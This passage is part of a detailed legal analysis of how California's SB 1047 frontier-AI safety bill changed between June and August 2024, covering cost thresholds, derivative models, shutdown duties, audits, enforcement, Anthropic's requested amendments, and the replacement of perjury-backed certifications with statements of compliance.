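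The bill's reach would therefore have shrunk over time. At the price implied by the illustrative company's figures, $100 million buys 0.75 × 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold determines which models are covered. If prices fell to a quarter of that level, $100 million would buy 3 × 10^26 operations, and a developer could train a model with three times the threshold number of operations without coming under the bill. Better algorithms would also make such a model more capable than one trained with as many operations in 2024. Under the deleted performance test, these improvements would have brought more models into the bill.

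Mowshowitz called the bill "severely weakened", and MultiState reported that other supporters of regulation thought the floor diluted the bill's purpose and shortened its useful life. Yet Mowshowitz hoped the practical loss would be small. The largest companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, so a developer just below the floor could usually have claimed an exemption by pointing to a stronger model that already had one. The floor spared such a developer little more than paperwork. This reasoning depended on the exemption, which the Assembly removed two weeks later.

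The cost floor weakened the claim that the bill would burden universities and small startups. An organization that spent less than $100 million on computing power for a model now had no developer duties for that model, however well it performed.

### Fine-tuned models and downloaded copies

The 5 June text was the first version of the bill to limit how much fine-tuning a model could receive and still count as a derivative. The limit was 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original, or 3.75 × 10^25 operations for the illustrative company's model.

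The change addressed two complaints. Companies releasing open weights had faced responsibility for whatever others built on their models, even after extensive retraining. Chamber of Progress had made the opposite complaint on behalf of new entrants, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that the lighter treatment of derivatives favored the largest existing models and those built on them. From June, a company that retrained a model heavily enough could no longer rely on that lighter treatment.

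Mowshowitz had proposed a similar rule and called the test "a big very welcome fix". He summarized it as moving responsibility to whoever did the additional training, but the text only said that the resulting model was not a derivative. Its maker had a covered model's duties only if the model also met the compute and cost tests, and the text did not say whether the original training counted toward them. If the original training did not count, someone could further train a model with 30 percent of the original computing power and produce one for which nobody had those duties. Mowshowitz wanted the text to make clear that "fine-tuning" included large-scale further training of the kind used to build a model in the first place.

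The test also created a new disclosure duty. A developer that let others fine-tune its model had to give them enough information to work out whether they had passed the 25 percent threshold. In practice, this meant revealing how much computing power the developer had used, which companies often keep secret.

For open-weight developers, Wiener also rewrote the definition of a full shutdown. The earlier definition covered every copy on computers controlled by "a person", without specifying who, and supporters of open models worried that only a company with a closed model could comply. The June text limited it to computers controlled by the original model's developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a license that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, such as a standard open license, which lets anyone who accepts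 the terms download the model.

Developers also no longer had to report safety incidents involving derivatives outside their control. Mowshowitz thought the shutdown requirement had never covered copies held by others, so the new definition only made an existing exception explicit. He objected to the exception because nobody can shut down a dangerous model once its weights are public.

These changes removed a requirement that might have been impossible to meet, but releasing a dangerous model openly was still difficult. A developer without an exemption still had to meet the bill's conditions for release, which included safeguards that someone with the weights might be able to remove.

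### Penalties based on the price of computing power

On 5 June, Wiener changed the basis for the caps on civil penalties to only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, valued at average cloud prices at the time of training. Earlier texts used the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labor. The caps stayed at 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

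This probably lowered the maximum penalty for most developers. If the illustrative company had spent $100 million on data and other non-labor costs in addition to its $200 million of computing power, its caps would have fallen from $30 million and $90 million to $20 million and $60 million. A company that owned its chips and trained at well below market prices might have faced a higher cap.

The new method was also harder to manipulate. Mowshowitz liked it because a court would no longer depend on a company's own account of its model's cost. He compared the problem to "Hollywood accounting", the film industry's practice of arranging a film's books to hide profits.

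Wiener said the June amendments would focus the bill on "well-resourced developers" without putting new burdens on startups. According to MultiState, he was responding to industry concerns. He also called the bill a "work in progress" and invited further suggestions. Mowshowitz blamed lobbyists and exaggerated claims about the bill for pressuring Wiener to add the cost floor. Some observers already doubted that the bill would become law, because Governor Newsom had warned in a speech the week before against overregulating AI. He had not yet taken a position on SB 1047.

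## Mid-June and July 2024: the exemption removed, and the objections that followed

Between 18 June and 2 July 2024, two Assembly committees rewrote most of SB 1047's developer duties and its whole enforcement section. The privacy committee removed the limited duty exemption, so developers now had the full duties for every covered model. The Judiciary Committee then set new terms for lawsuits. Its version of the bill was printed on 3 July. Investors, academics and AI companies criticized that version over the summer, and the August amendments changed it.

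The privacy committee's staff drafted the first set of changes, which Wiener accepted at the 18 June hearing. According to the CalMatters transcript, he thanked the chair and her staff for working "very intensively" on the bill and named the removal of the exemption first among the amendments.

### Why the committee removed the exemption

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for removing the exemption. Its staff found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed, and they quoted CalChamber's "catch-22" argument at length. They also thought the exemption was inconsistent with the rest of the bill, because if models above the compute threshold were inherently risky, it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models".

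The 5 June text let developers claim the exemption before training and again after testing the finished model. The first reason supported removing only the pre-training route, because a developer with test results was no longer guessing about a model that did not exist. The committee removed both routes, along with the clause that protected developers who made a good faith error about the exemption.

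CalChamber had complained that developers could not obtain the exemption. The committee responded by removing the exemption, which left CalChamber's members with more to do than before.

In the earlier example, a rival has an exemption for a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. Under the 5 June text, the company could have relied on the benchmark comparison and trained without a protocol. Under the 20 June text, it could no longer rely on the rival's results and had to take the full set of precautions before it started training.

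One objection to the change was that it raised costs without improving safety. A company whose model was clearly weaker than one already in public use would now have to pay for tests, paperwork and eventually outside audits, and would probably learn nothing new about the danger. The objection has some merit for companies behind the frontier, but the change made little difference to those at the frontier, which would probably have trained under safeguards anyway.

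There was also a safety argument for the change, since it ended the benchmark comparison, which could clear a model on weak evidence. The new duties were partly proportionate to risk. Security measures had to be "appropriate in light of the risks" and safeguards had to be reasonable, so a developer of a harmless model could keep both modest. But the developer could not avoid the fixed costs of the protocol, the tests and the certifications.

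The committee offered developers of harmless models a different kind of relief. From 2027, the Frontier Model Division would reset the compute threshold by regulation each year, and could raise it if models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be safe. Raising the threshold would release a whole class of models at once, whereas the exemption would have released them individually. Until 2027, the developer of a harmless covered model would have no way to be released from the bill's duties.

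The division could also lower the threshold, but the cost floor limited the effect. At the illustrative company's prices, lowering it below 0.75 × 10^26 operations would not have covered any more models trained from scratch.

### Lighter duties before training

The 20 June text also relaxed some duties. The February bill had barred a developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee replaced that ban with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" to prevent unreasonable risks, and kept the outright prohibition only for commercial or public use and for release.

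Developers no longer had to implement all covered guidance. They only had to "consider" applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organizations. A company could now read a recommendation, record why it did not suit its model and do something else.

The committee thought it was closing a gap in the rule on releasing models. The old text said that developers shall "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff cited the Merriam-Webster dictionary to argue that this might only require a developer to try its best. The new text said that a developer "shall not" release such a model. A court would probably have read the old wording as a prohibition too, since it said that developers "shall" refrain, so the change mainly ruled out a weaker reading and added little to the duty itself.

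### "Unreasonable risk" replaces "hazardous capability"

In June the bill's standard changed from what a model was able to do to how much risk it posed. A protocol now had to provide reasonable assurance that a developer following it would not produce a covered model or derivative "that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The amendments removed both the requirement that a model not even "come close" to a dangerous ability and the separate margin for safety.

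The "unreasonable risk" standard helped developers of capable models with good safeguards by making those safeguards part of the main test. A model might know enough biology to help a weapons maker and still pose an acceptable risk if the company kept the weights private, blocked dangerous requests and watched for misuse. The earlier text had also let developers rely on safeguards, but only as an alternative to showing that the model lacked hazardous capabilities.

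The committee made the bill stricter on another point. Under the old definition, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The staff worried that if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its developer might escape the bill because a person with a knife could have done the same harm as easily.

The new text removed the comparison and excluded only harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to protect developers whose models repeated what anyone could find online, and the new text was closer to that aim. But a model could do more for an attacker than supply information. If it wrote working attack code slightly faster than an existing tool, the old comparison might have excused the developer, but the new exclusion might not.

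The staff called their solution imperfect, noting that information found online might itself have come from another advanced model. The 3 July text dealt with this by requiring that the information be accessible "from sources other than a covered model". It also excluded harms caused by a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause them.

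The Judiciary Committee's text also narrowed the list of critical harms. A cyberattack now counted only if a model had provided "precise instructions" for it. For harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, the 20 June text had required conduct amounting to a serious or violent felony. The 3 July text instead covered crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence that resulted in death, great bodily injury or damage to property. These included some crimes that California does not classify as serious or violent. The threshold of mass casualties or $500 million of damage did not change.

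### Developers, derivatives and shutdown

The committee redefined "developer" as the person who performed the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tuned one using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Owning a model no longer made a company a developer. The staff said they wanted to focus on people in a position to comply. They also disliked the old list of exclusions, which exempted computing clusters, for example, and asked whether OpenAI might escape the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there.

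The new definition settled most disputes over who was responsible, but it created a problem when a model was sold. If the example company sold its model to another firm, it would remain the developer even though it no longer controlled the model, and the buyer would run the model without being its developer.

The committee also found a loophole for copies. The old text exempted derivative models from most duties and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, even if the original developer owned them. A company could in theory train a model, copy it to another set of machines and claim that the copy was exempt. The 20 June text made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

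The amendments recommended in the committee's analysis also removed most of the basis for an objection from Chamber of Progress, which had argued that lighter rules for derivatives would entrench the largest existing models. The analysis still included that objection. Original developers had to implement reasonable safeguards to prevent derivatives, including those made by strangers, from causing critical harm. This burden was heaviest for developers releasing open weights. The committee staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning by others, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible".

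Developers of open models got most of what they had asked for on shutdown. "Full shutdown" now meant stopping training, a covered model, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, the duty did not cover a copy on someone else's computer. The staff added that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware rather than the model. The words "controlled by a developer" did not apply to covered models themselves until the enrolled text, as published by the California Legislature.

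### Audits from 2028

The 20 June text required outside audits for the first time. From 1 January 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model. Under earlier texts, the Frontier Model Division only had to set up an optional accreditation process.

The division would accredit the auditors who decided whether a company could release a model, and from 2027 it would also decide how large a model had to be to come under the bill. Because this gave the division considerable power, the committee put it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Governor would appoint three members, one each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, and the two houses of the Legislature would appoint the other two.

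Two weeks later, the Judiciary Committee's text withdrew the certificate. In the 3 July print from the California Legislature, a developer had to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028 and include the latest report in its annual certification. The report had to assess the company's compliance and internal controls, list any violations found and carry the lead auditor's signature. A bad report could give the Attorney General evidence, but it did not block a release. The committee also dropped accreditation, leaving the division to issue guidance on good auditing. (The August amendments later moved the first audits up to 2026.)

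### The text of 3 July

Removing the exemption reduced the number of certifications from three to two, because developers no longer claimed before training that a model was safe. Both remaining certifications were under penalty of perjury.

A developer had to file the first certification within 30 days of making a covered model or derivative available for commercial or public use. In it, the developer certified compliance with section 22603, the bill's main list of duties. The text did not specify which officer had to sign. A derivative needed no separate certification if the developer had already filed one for the original model.

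The second was the annual certification, which the chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign. The developer had to submit it for as long as the model or any derivative under the developer's control remained in commercial or public use. The certification now had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, whereas earlier versions of the bill had required information about hazardous capabilities.

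The committees had also required the officer signing the annual certification to explain how he or she had checked the company's compliance, including the documents reviewed, the tests performed and the contact details of any outsiders relied on. This made it harder to sign carelessly and gave an honest officer a record to point to if the company later turned out to have broken a rule.

Wiener had promised the privacy committee that he would work with the Judiciary Committee to restructure enforcement, so the 3 July text replaced the old enforcement section.

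| Subject | 20 June text | 3 July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | The Attorney General, if he "finds" that someone is violating the bill | The Attorney General, to enforce any provision; the Labor Commissioner, over whistleblower violations that also break the Labor Code |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then up to 30 percent; none for violations before 1 January 2026 | The same |
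| Order to delete a model | Only after harm or an imminent risk to public safety; none for violations before 2026 | Only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk; no delay |
| Order for a full shutdown | No such condition, except for violations before 2026 | The same condition as for deletion |
| Damages | For people harmed, including punitive damages; none for violations before 1 July 2025 | Damages, and punitive damages under the Civil Code; no delay |
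| Attorney's fees | Not mentioned | Recoverable by the state |
| Outside audits | Certificate required before use or release, from 1 January 2028 | Annual audit from 1 January 2028 |

The penalty caps had not changed since 5 June. (The privacy committee's June summary still described them as shares of the whole non-labor cost of development, the basis that Wiener had replaced that day.)

As before, a developer could be penalized even if no harm had occurred, but a court could order a model's deletion only after harm or in response to an imminent risk to public safety. That condition now covered shutdown orders too, which corrected an oddity dating from February. It was still fairly easy to meet once any accident had happened, because the harm did not have to be a critical harm and the text did not require that the developer's violation had caused it. A court could also grant "any other relief"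 it considered appropriate, and the condition did not apply to that relief.

Some of the changes exposed developers to more liability. The new section kept the delay until 2026 only for civil penalties, so damages and court orders would have been available as soon as the law took effect. It also voided contracts that shifted liability for a violation onto customers in exchange for access to a model. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that summarized the July text for clients, grouped this rule with the one on subsidiaries because both stopped developers from using legal arrangements to escape liability.

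The Judiciary Committee's text also broadened whistleblower protections. Employees could report to the Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General, and the rules now bound a developer's contractors and subcontractors. An employee could report that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. Employees at AI companies had been asking for broader protection. The privacy committee had opened its analysis with a June letter in which current and former staff wrote that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

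### Objections over the summer

By mid-July, law firms were telling clients to take the bill seriously. Orrick (2024) wrote on 19 July that it would impose "substantial compliance obligations" on those training the most powerful and well-funded models. Some opponents wanted no rules for developers, while others objected to particular duties.

CalChamber, writing for a coalition of trade associations, belonged mostly to the first group. It argued that the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI, not the technology itself, and that liability should rest with the person who intended to do harm. It also complained of vague requirements, conflicts with federal rules, and penalties that made AI "too risky" as a business in California.

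The argument for regulating how models are used, rather than how they are developed, works well for ordinary harms. A state can punish a bank for using a biased lending model without regulating whoever trained it. The argument is weaker for the harms in SB 1047, because a person planning mass murder with a biological weapon already faces the heaviest penalties, and another is unlikely to deter them. The developer is better placed to test the model and make it refuse dangerous requests. CalChamber's objection was stronger where the developer no longer controlled the model, as with open weights.

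The privacy committee's staff answered the complaint about burdens by calling the bill's requirements "not onerous". They cited the $100 million floor and the tests that leading developers already claimed to perform. They also denied that the bill created a licensing system, which was correct, since a developer needed nobody's approval to train or release a model. But the 20 June text they recommended came closer to licensing than they acknowledged, because from 2028 no developer could have released a covered model without an accredited auditor's certificate. The Judiciary Committee removed that requirement.

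Investors' objections focused on competition. On 1 July, while some opponents were claiming that developers could go to prison, Wiener wrote to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to dispute its public comments about the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August, accepting that Wiener meant well but saying the bill would hinder investment, weaken the United States' lead in AI and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry.

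The bill's cost threshold already excluded startups that trained cheaper models from scratch, so the firm's argument was strongest for startups that depended on larger companies' models. Many startups build products on open-weight models. If a company like Meta had stopped publishing its best models to avoid responsibility for derivatives, those startups would have lost access to them even though the bill did not cover the startups themselves.

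Academics had the same worry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune on 6 August that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict and discourage open releases, which would deprive university researchers of models to study. She also objected to the shutdown requirement, but that criticism was out of date because the bill had exempted downloaded copies two months earlier. Her objection about misuse still applied, since developers had to guard against harm from derivatives they did not control.

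Wiener responded to critics who feared for open models mainly with the June amendments on shutdown. He offered researchers and startups CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, which he told the privacy committee would let them take part in developing large AI systems. This assurance was weak in 2024 because the Legislature had not yet appropriated the money the cluster needed.

### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

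The most influential criticism came from Anthropic, a company that shared the bill's aims. On 23 July it wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, taking the position "support if amended" (Anthropic, 2024). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, and Oakland Privacy had registered the same position in June, but Anthropic trained some of the most capable models in the world and would itself have had to follow the law.

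Anthropic's main complaint was that the bill allowed enforcement before any harm occurred. Under the 3 July text, the Attorney General could sue over a breach of any duty in section 22603, including the duty to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance of safety. Anthropic argued that the catastrophes the bill covered were still hypothetical and that developers were still learning how to prevent them. It thought the state should let companies choose their precautions and hold them responsible if they caused a catastrophe.

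The company accepted that the state could enforce the law before a disaster if a developer failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about one, or had a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each developer would decide what its protocol contained.

Anthropic then proposed that, if a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the developer's protocol would help determine whether it had taken reasonable care. A company could legally write a thin protocol, but it would be more likely to lose in court if the protocol's thinness contributed to a catastrophe.

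The July text already contained a weaker version of this idea. The Frontier Model Division was to draft model jury instructions under which jurors would consider how rigorous a developer's protocol was and compare it with the protocols of similar developers. But the state's Judicial Council could decline to adopt the instructions, and Anthropic wanted the rule in the statute.

Suppose the illustrative company writes a protocol with no serious test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Under the 3 July text, the Attorney General could sue before release, arguing that the protocol did not provide reasonable assurance. Under Anthropic's proposal, he would normally have to wait for harm to occur, unless the danger was imminent. If the model later helped someone cause mass casualties, the missing test would count heavily against the company.

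The disagreement was about how well liability deters a company from risking very rare and very large harms. A developer may discount a disaster it thinks unlikely, and it cannot pay more than it owns, so damages beyond its assets add little deterrence. Both are reasons to enforce precautions early. Anthropic wanted to wait because a regulator might lock in the wrong precautions while the science was young. That concern was a better reason to wait on the details of testing than on basic neglect, for which Anthropic's proposal kept some early enforcement.

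Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division for the same reason. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the company considered the division's prescriptive guidance, backed by enforcement before any harm occurred, too inflexible for an early stage of AI development. The July text did not make clear how prescriptive the guidance would be. Developers only had to "consider" it, but the division could also issue "more specific components of or requirements under" their duties. Anthropic proposed giving the power to adjust the compute threshold to the existing Government Operations Agency, which could only raise it.

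Its other requests concerned provisions that it thought had little to do with developer safety or went too far. It wanted to delete the rule requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, and the "know-your-customer" rule, which required cloud companies to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. It also asked for more than the allowed 72 hours to report safety incidents, and for whistleblower protections to cover only reports of false statements about a protocol or failures to follow it.

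In August, Wiener adopted Anthropic's largest requests but left others unmet. In its letter that month, the company wrote that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and it listed customer checks, incident reporting and whistleblower rules as unresolved (Anthropic, 2024). Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also described the 72-hour deadline as still in place. When Anthropic endorsed a later California bill in 2025, it still criticized SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates."

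| Anthropic's request | Its reason | Outcome in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Best practices were unsettled, and liability for actual catastrophes would deter carelessness | **Partly adopted:** narrower penalties, but injunctions remained available before harm |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Developers would have freedom in writing protocols and a reason to write good ones | **Adopted** |
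| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Its guidance would be too rigid for a young field | **Adopted**, though the Government Operations Agency took over some powers, including binding requirements for auditors |
| Delete the uniform pricing rule | It was unrelated to safety and might distort the market | **Adopted** |
| Delete customer checks by cloud companies | They duplicated federal requirements and did not concern developers | **Refused** |
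| Allow more time to report safety incidents | The notice period was too short | **Refused:** 72 hours stayed |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Broad wording invited reports with little connection to catastrophic risk | **Refused** |

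## August 2024: signed statements replace certifications under perjury

Both certifications in the July text were under penalty of perjury, and some opponents told startup founders that the bill could send them to jail. The August amendments removed the perjury provisions. Developers would instead send the Attorney General a signed "statement of compliance". They would also publish documents that, under the earlier text, would have gone only to the state.

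### What an officer risked under the July text

To commit perjury, a signer must willfully state something material that they know is false. California's standard jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), adds that the signer must have known the statement was under penalty of perjury and intended to certify falsely.

Under the California Penal Code's chapter *Perjury And Subornation Of Perjury* (2007), one witness's word is not enough to prove that a statement was false. An employee who reported a false certification would therefore have needed supporting evidence, such as test logs or emails.

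The annual certification in the California Legislature's 3 July text still covered both facts, such as whether the company had sent the state its protocol, and judgments, such as whether the protocol gave reasonable assurance of safety.

Suppose the illustrative company's experts test its model for help with biological weapons and find nothing alarming. The company releases the model, and its chief technology officer signs the certification. Six months later, a criminal finds a way around the safeguards. The officer has not committed perjury, because the officer believed the certification was true. If the company had never run the tests and the officer had known this, signing would have been perjury even if nobody misused the model. A chief executive who deliberately got the officer to sign the false certification would have faced the same sentence.

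It is less certain that an officer who signed without checking would have committed perjury. Under section 125 of the Penal Code, stating without qualification something one does not know to be true is equivalent to stating something one knows to be false. In *People v. Bass*, a witness denied having knowingly sworn to anything false. The California Court of Appeal answered that he had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly", which "might well constitute perjury".

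A chief technology officer who certified that the model's weights were secure without asking the security team would therefore have risked committing perjury. But honest belief remained a defense, and section 125 applies only to unqualified statements.

### The claim that developers could go to jail for unforeseen misuse

Y Combinator, which funds and advises early-stage startups, made the best-known version of the claim in a letter that about 140 AI startups also signed. It warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a narrower claim on its website, writing that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency. That was true only if the misrepresentation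 was deliberate, a condition the firm left out.

Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), calling Y Combinator's claim "categorically false". He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, as it does on a tax return or a driver's license application, and that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". A few days later he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

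Wiener was right about the law on the main point. A developer that failed to foresee misuse might have broken one of the bill's civil rules if a reasonable developer would have foreseen it, but whether anyone had committed a crime depended on what the signer knew. Wiener's phrase "an intentional lie" was a little too reassuring because it left out the rule on unqualified statements. However, that rule punishes people for claiming knowledge they lack, which an officer could easily avoid doing.

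Dean Ball had made a more careful argument in *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, written in May. He asked what lying to the government could mean when developers had to certify that their models were "impossible to misuse". This exaggerated the May standard, but his question had some merit, because a developer seeking the limited duty exemption had to certify a conclusion about what its model could do. By July the bill no longer included the exemption, and developers instead had to certify that they had followed the rules.

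Ball also argued that the Frontier Model Division could influence perjury trials through the model jury instructions it was to draft. In the July text, those instructions covered "actions involving violations of Section 22603", meaning lawsuits over the developer's duties. Perjury is a separate crime with its own jury instruction. A poor protocol could have helped the state win a civil case, but an officer who certified honestly would not have committed perjury because of it.

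He also cited the Senate Appropriations Committee, which had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses. This confirmed that people can go to jail for perjury, which Wiener did not dispute.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, also rejected Y Combinator's claim. It added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. It mentioned a more serious worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision against a company.

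That worry had some basis in the July text. The annual certification covered contested judgments, including whether a released model posed an unreasonable risk. A prosecutor could have used an email in which the officer expressed doubts as evidence that the officer did not believe the certification. A conviction would still have been difficult, but an investigation alone can be damaging. The threat might also have discouraged staff from putting their doubts in writing, even though the bill relied on companies to examine their own models honestly.

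Brookings thought misconceptions about the bill had contributed to the opposition that the amendments were meant to satisfy. Removing the threat of perjury also had a political advantage. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the August changes might make the bill more likely to pass.

### The statement of compliance

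Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance with section 22603 every year for as long as the model, or any derivative under the developer's control, remained in commercial or public use. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign, but no longer under penalty of perjury. The statement had to contain at least:

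- an assessment of the critical harms that the model and its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable, and the outcome of the developer's own assessment before release
- an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent such harms
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and contact information for any third parties the officer had relied on

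These contents were close to those of the July certification. The July text had required the certification to specify the nature and magnitude of the possible harms, while the final text required only "an assessment" of them. This small change favored the officer, because a statement that is openly a judgment is harder to call false.

The developer also had to submit a statement within 30 days of first releasing the model, and the August amendments added requirements for it. The July text did not specify who had to sign the certification on release or what it had to contain. The final text required the same contents and senior signature as the annual statement.

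The 30 days now also started before release if the model was used earlier for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. If the illustrative company used its model in March to write software for its own products and released the model in September, the first statement would be due in April.

### Liability for a false statement

The enrolled bill contained no civil penalty specifically for a false statement of compliance, so Tech Policy Press's summary of the August amendments as "replacing criminal penalties for perjury with civil penalties" is not quite accurate. A false statement could violate section 22603, but the bill's main civil penalty now applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

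Nathan Calvin, a supporter of the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that the statements would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents", but he did not name the law. Brookings described it as California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government.

Section 115 of the California Penal Code (2024) makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. The amended bill contained no criminal penalties, as the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* said, but an officer who lied to the Attorney General might still have committed a felony under this law.

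It is uncertain whether a statement of compliance would count as an instrument. The Judicial Council of California's *Procuring Filing of False Document or Offering False Document for Filing* quotes a court's remark that California courts have been reluctant to count every document that can be filed in a public office as an instrument. Courts have counted false bail bonds, falsified probation work referrals and, in a 2004 case, fishing records. The fishing records are probably the closest comparison, and they suggest that a prosecutor would have had at least an arguable case.

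A separate section of the Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to lie in connection with certain investigations that the head of a state department conducts into businesses. That section might have covered an officer who repeated a false claim after the Attorney General began investigating, but probably not a false claim in a routine annual filing.

The bill also banned "false or materially misleading statements" about a developer's protocol, as the July text had. The ban applied only if the statement also violated the state's competition laws, which include its unfair competition law, or some other state law. Because such statements were already illegal, the ban's main effect was to let the Attorney General use the bill's remedies, such as an injunction, against them.

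Under the final text, the chief technology officer who signed knowing that a team had skipped one of the protocol's tests would no longer have risked a perjury conviction, and would have faced at most a debatable charge under section 115. The company would have owed a civil penalty under the bill only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk.

Removing the perjury penalty probably mattered more than Brookings suggested. Brookings said the change might not make much difference because convictions are so rare, but personal criminal risk can give an officer a strong reason to ask for evidence before signing. The final text kept part of that pressure by requiring the officer to explain what he or she had checked.

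### Publication replaces the Frontier Model Division

The August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked, and changed most of the reporting rules at the same time.

| Subject | 3 July text | Enrolled text | Developer's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | To the Division, which could charge fees | To the Attorney General, without fees | Eased |
| Safety and security protocol | Full copy to the Division | Redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General, who could request the full version | Increased |
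| Updates to the protocol | Within 10 business days | Within 30 days of a material change | Eased |
| Specific tests | In the protocol, before training | In a record of tests and results, before release | Eased |
| Keeping protocols, test records and audit reports | No set period | While the model was available, plus five years | Increased |
| Annual outside audits | From 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2026 | Increased |
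| Audit reports | With the annual certification | Same publication rules as the protocol | Increased |
| Rules for auditors | Guidance from the Division | Binding regulations by 1 January 2027 | Increased indirectly |

Calvin explained that critics had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government, took over the Division's three most important jobs: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board of Frontier Models remained and had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. It grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

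The amendments also removed the Division's annual review of developers' certifications, its published summary of findings, its anonymized incident reports and its advice to the Attorney General on possible violations. The Attorney General would now receive the filings without a specialist office to help interpret them, so a vague or overconfident statement would be more likely to go unchallenged.

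Public scrutiny could have made up for some of this, because rival companies, researchers and journalists could have read a published protocol and pointed out its weaknesses. Mowshowitz called transparency the main thing the bill added to current law, and hoped it would push companies to do better. A misleading protocol written for customers and investors might also have violated the unfair competition law, which would have brought it under the bill's own ban.

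The bill would have let developers redact material from the documents they published only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. Those exceptions could have covered much of a testing method, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. Calvin expected audits to help keep redactions appropriate, because auditors would be able to see the full documents.

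### Deciding on tests after training

Until August, the protocol had to name the specific tests and passing results before training began. The final text required only a testing procedure at that stage. Before release, the developer had to record the specific tests and results, "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests.

Calvin's reason was that testing can be iterative, so a developer may be unable to specify its tests in advance. This was a fair point, because a model may turn out to have abilities nobody planned to test, and researchers may develop better tests while the model is still in training.

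But the July text had made developers state before training what test results they would accept. Suppose the illustrative company plans to compare novices using its model with novices using a search engine on tasks related to biological weapons. Under the July text, it would have had to say before training how large a difference it would accept, whereas the final text would have let it see the difference first and then argue that it was small enough. It would not have been bound by an earlier commitment, though it would still have had to show that it took reasonable care, and its records could have been used against it.

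The enrolled text required developers only to record and keep their test results, although Mowshowitz wrote in his summary that they would have to publish them. It gave the Attorney General an express right to request full protocols and audit reports, but not test records. The public would have learned about the tests mainly from what the developer and its auditor chose to leave unredacted.

### Earlier audits and penalties for auditors

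Amendments on either August 19 or August 22 made the annual audit requirement start two years earlier. Calvin's overview of the announced changes covered new rules for auditors but did not mention the earlier date. If Newsom had signed the bill, developers would have had one year after the law took effect to prepare for annual audits, instead of three.

Under the new schedule, audits would start in 2026, but the agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue its binding rules. Unless it issued them sooner, the first auditors might have had little to follow except "best practices for auditors".

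The final text also prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The sponsors' summary listed the penalty as $50,000 per violation, but the text allowed up to $100,000 for later violations and $10 million in total for related ones. The penalty clause mistakenly singled out paragraph (6), which covers publication of the audit report, instead of paragraph (7), which contained the ban on misrepresentation. The mistake probably did not matter, because the clause also covered intentional or reckless violations of the other audit rules.

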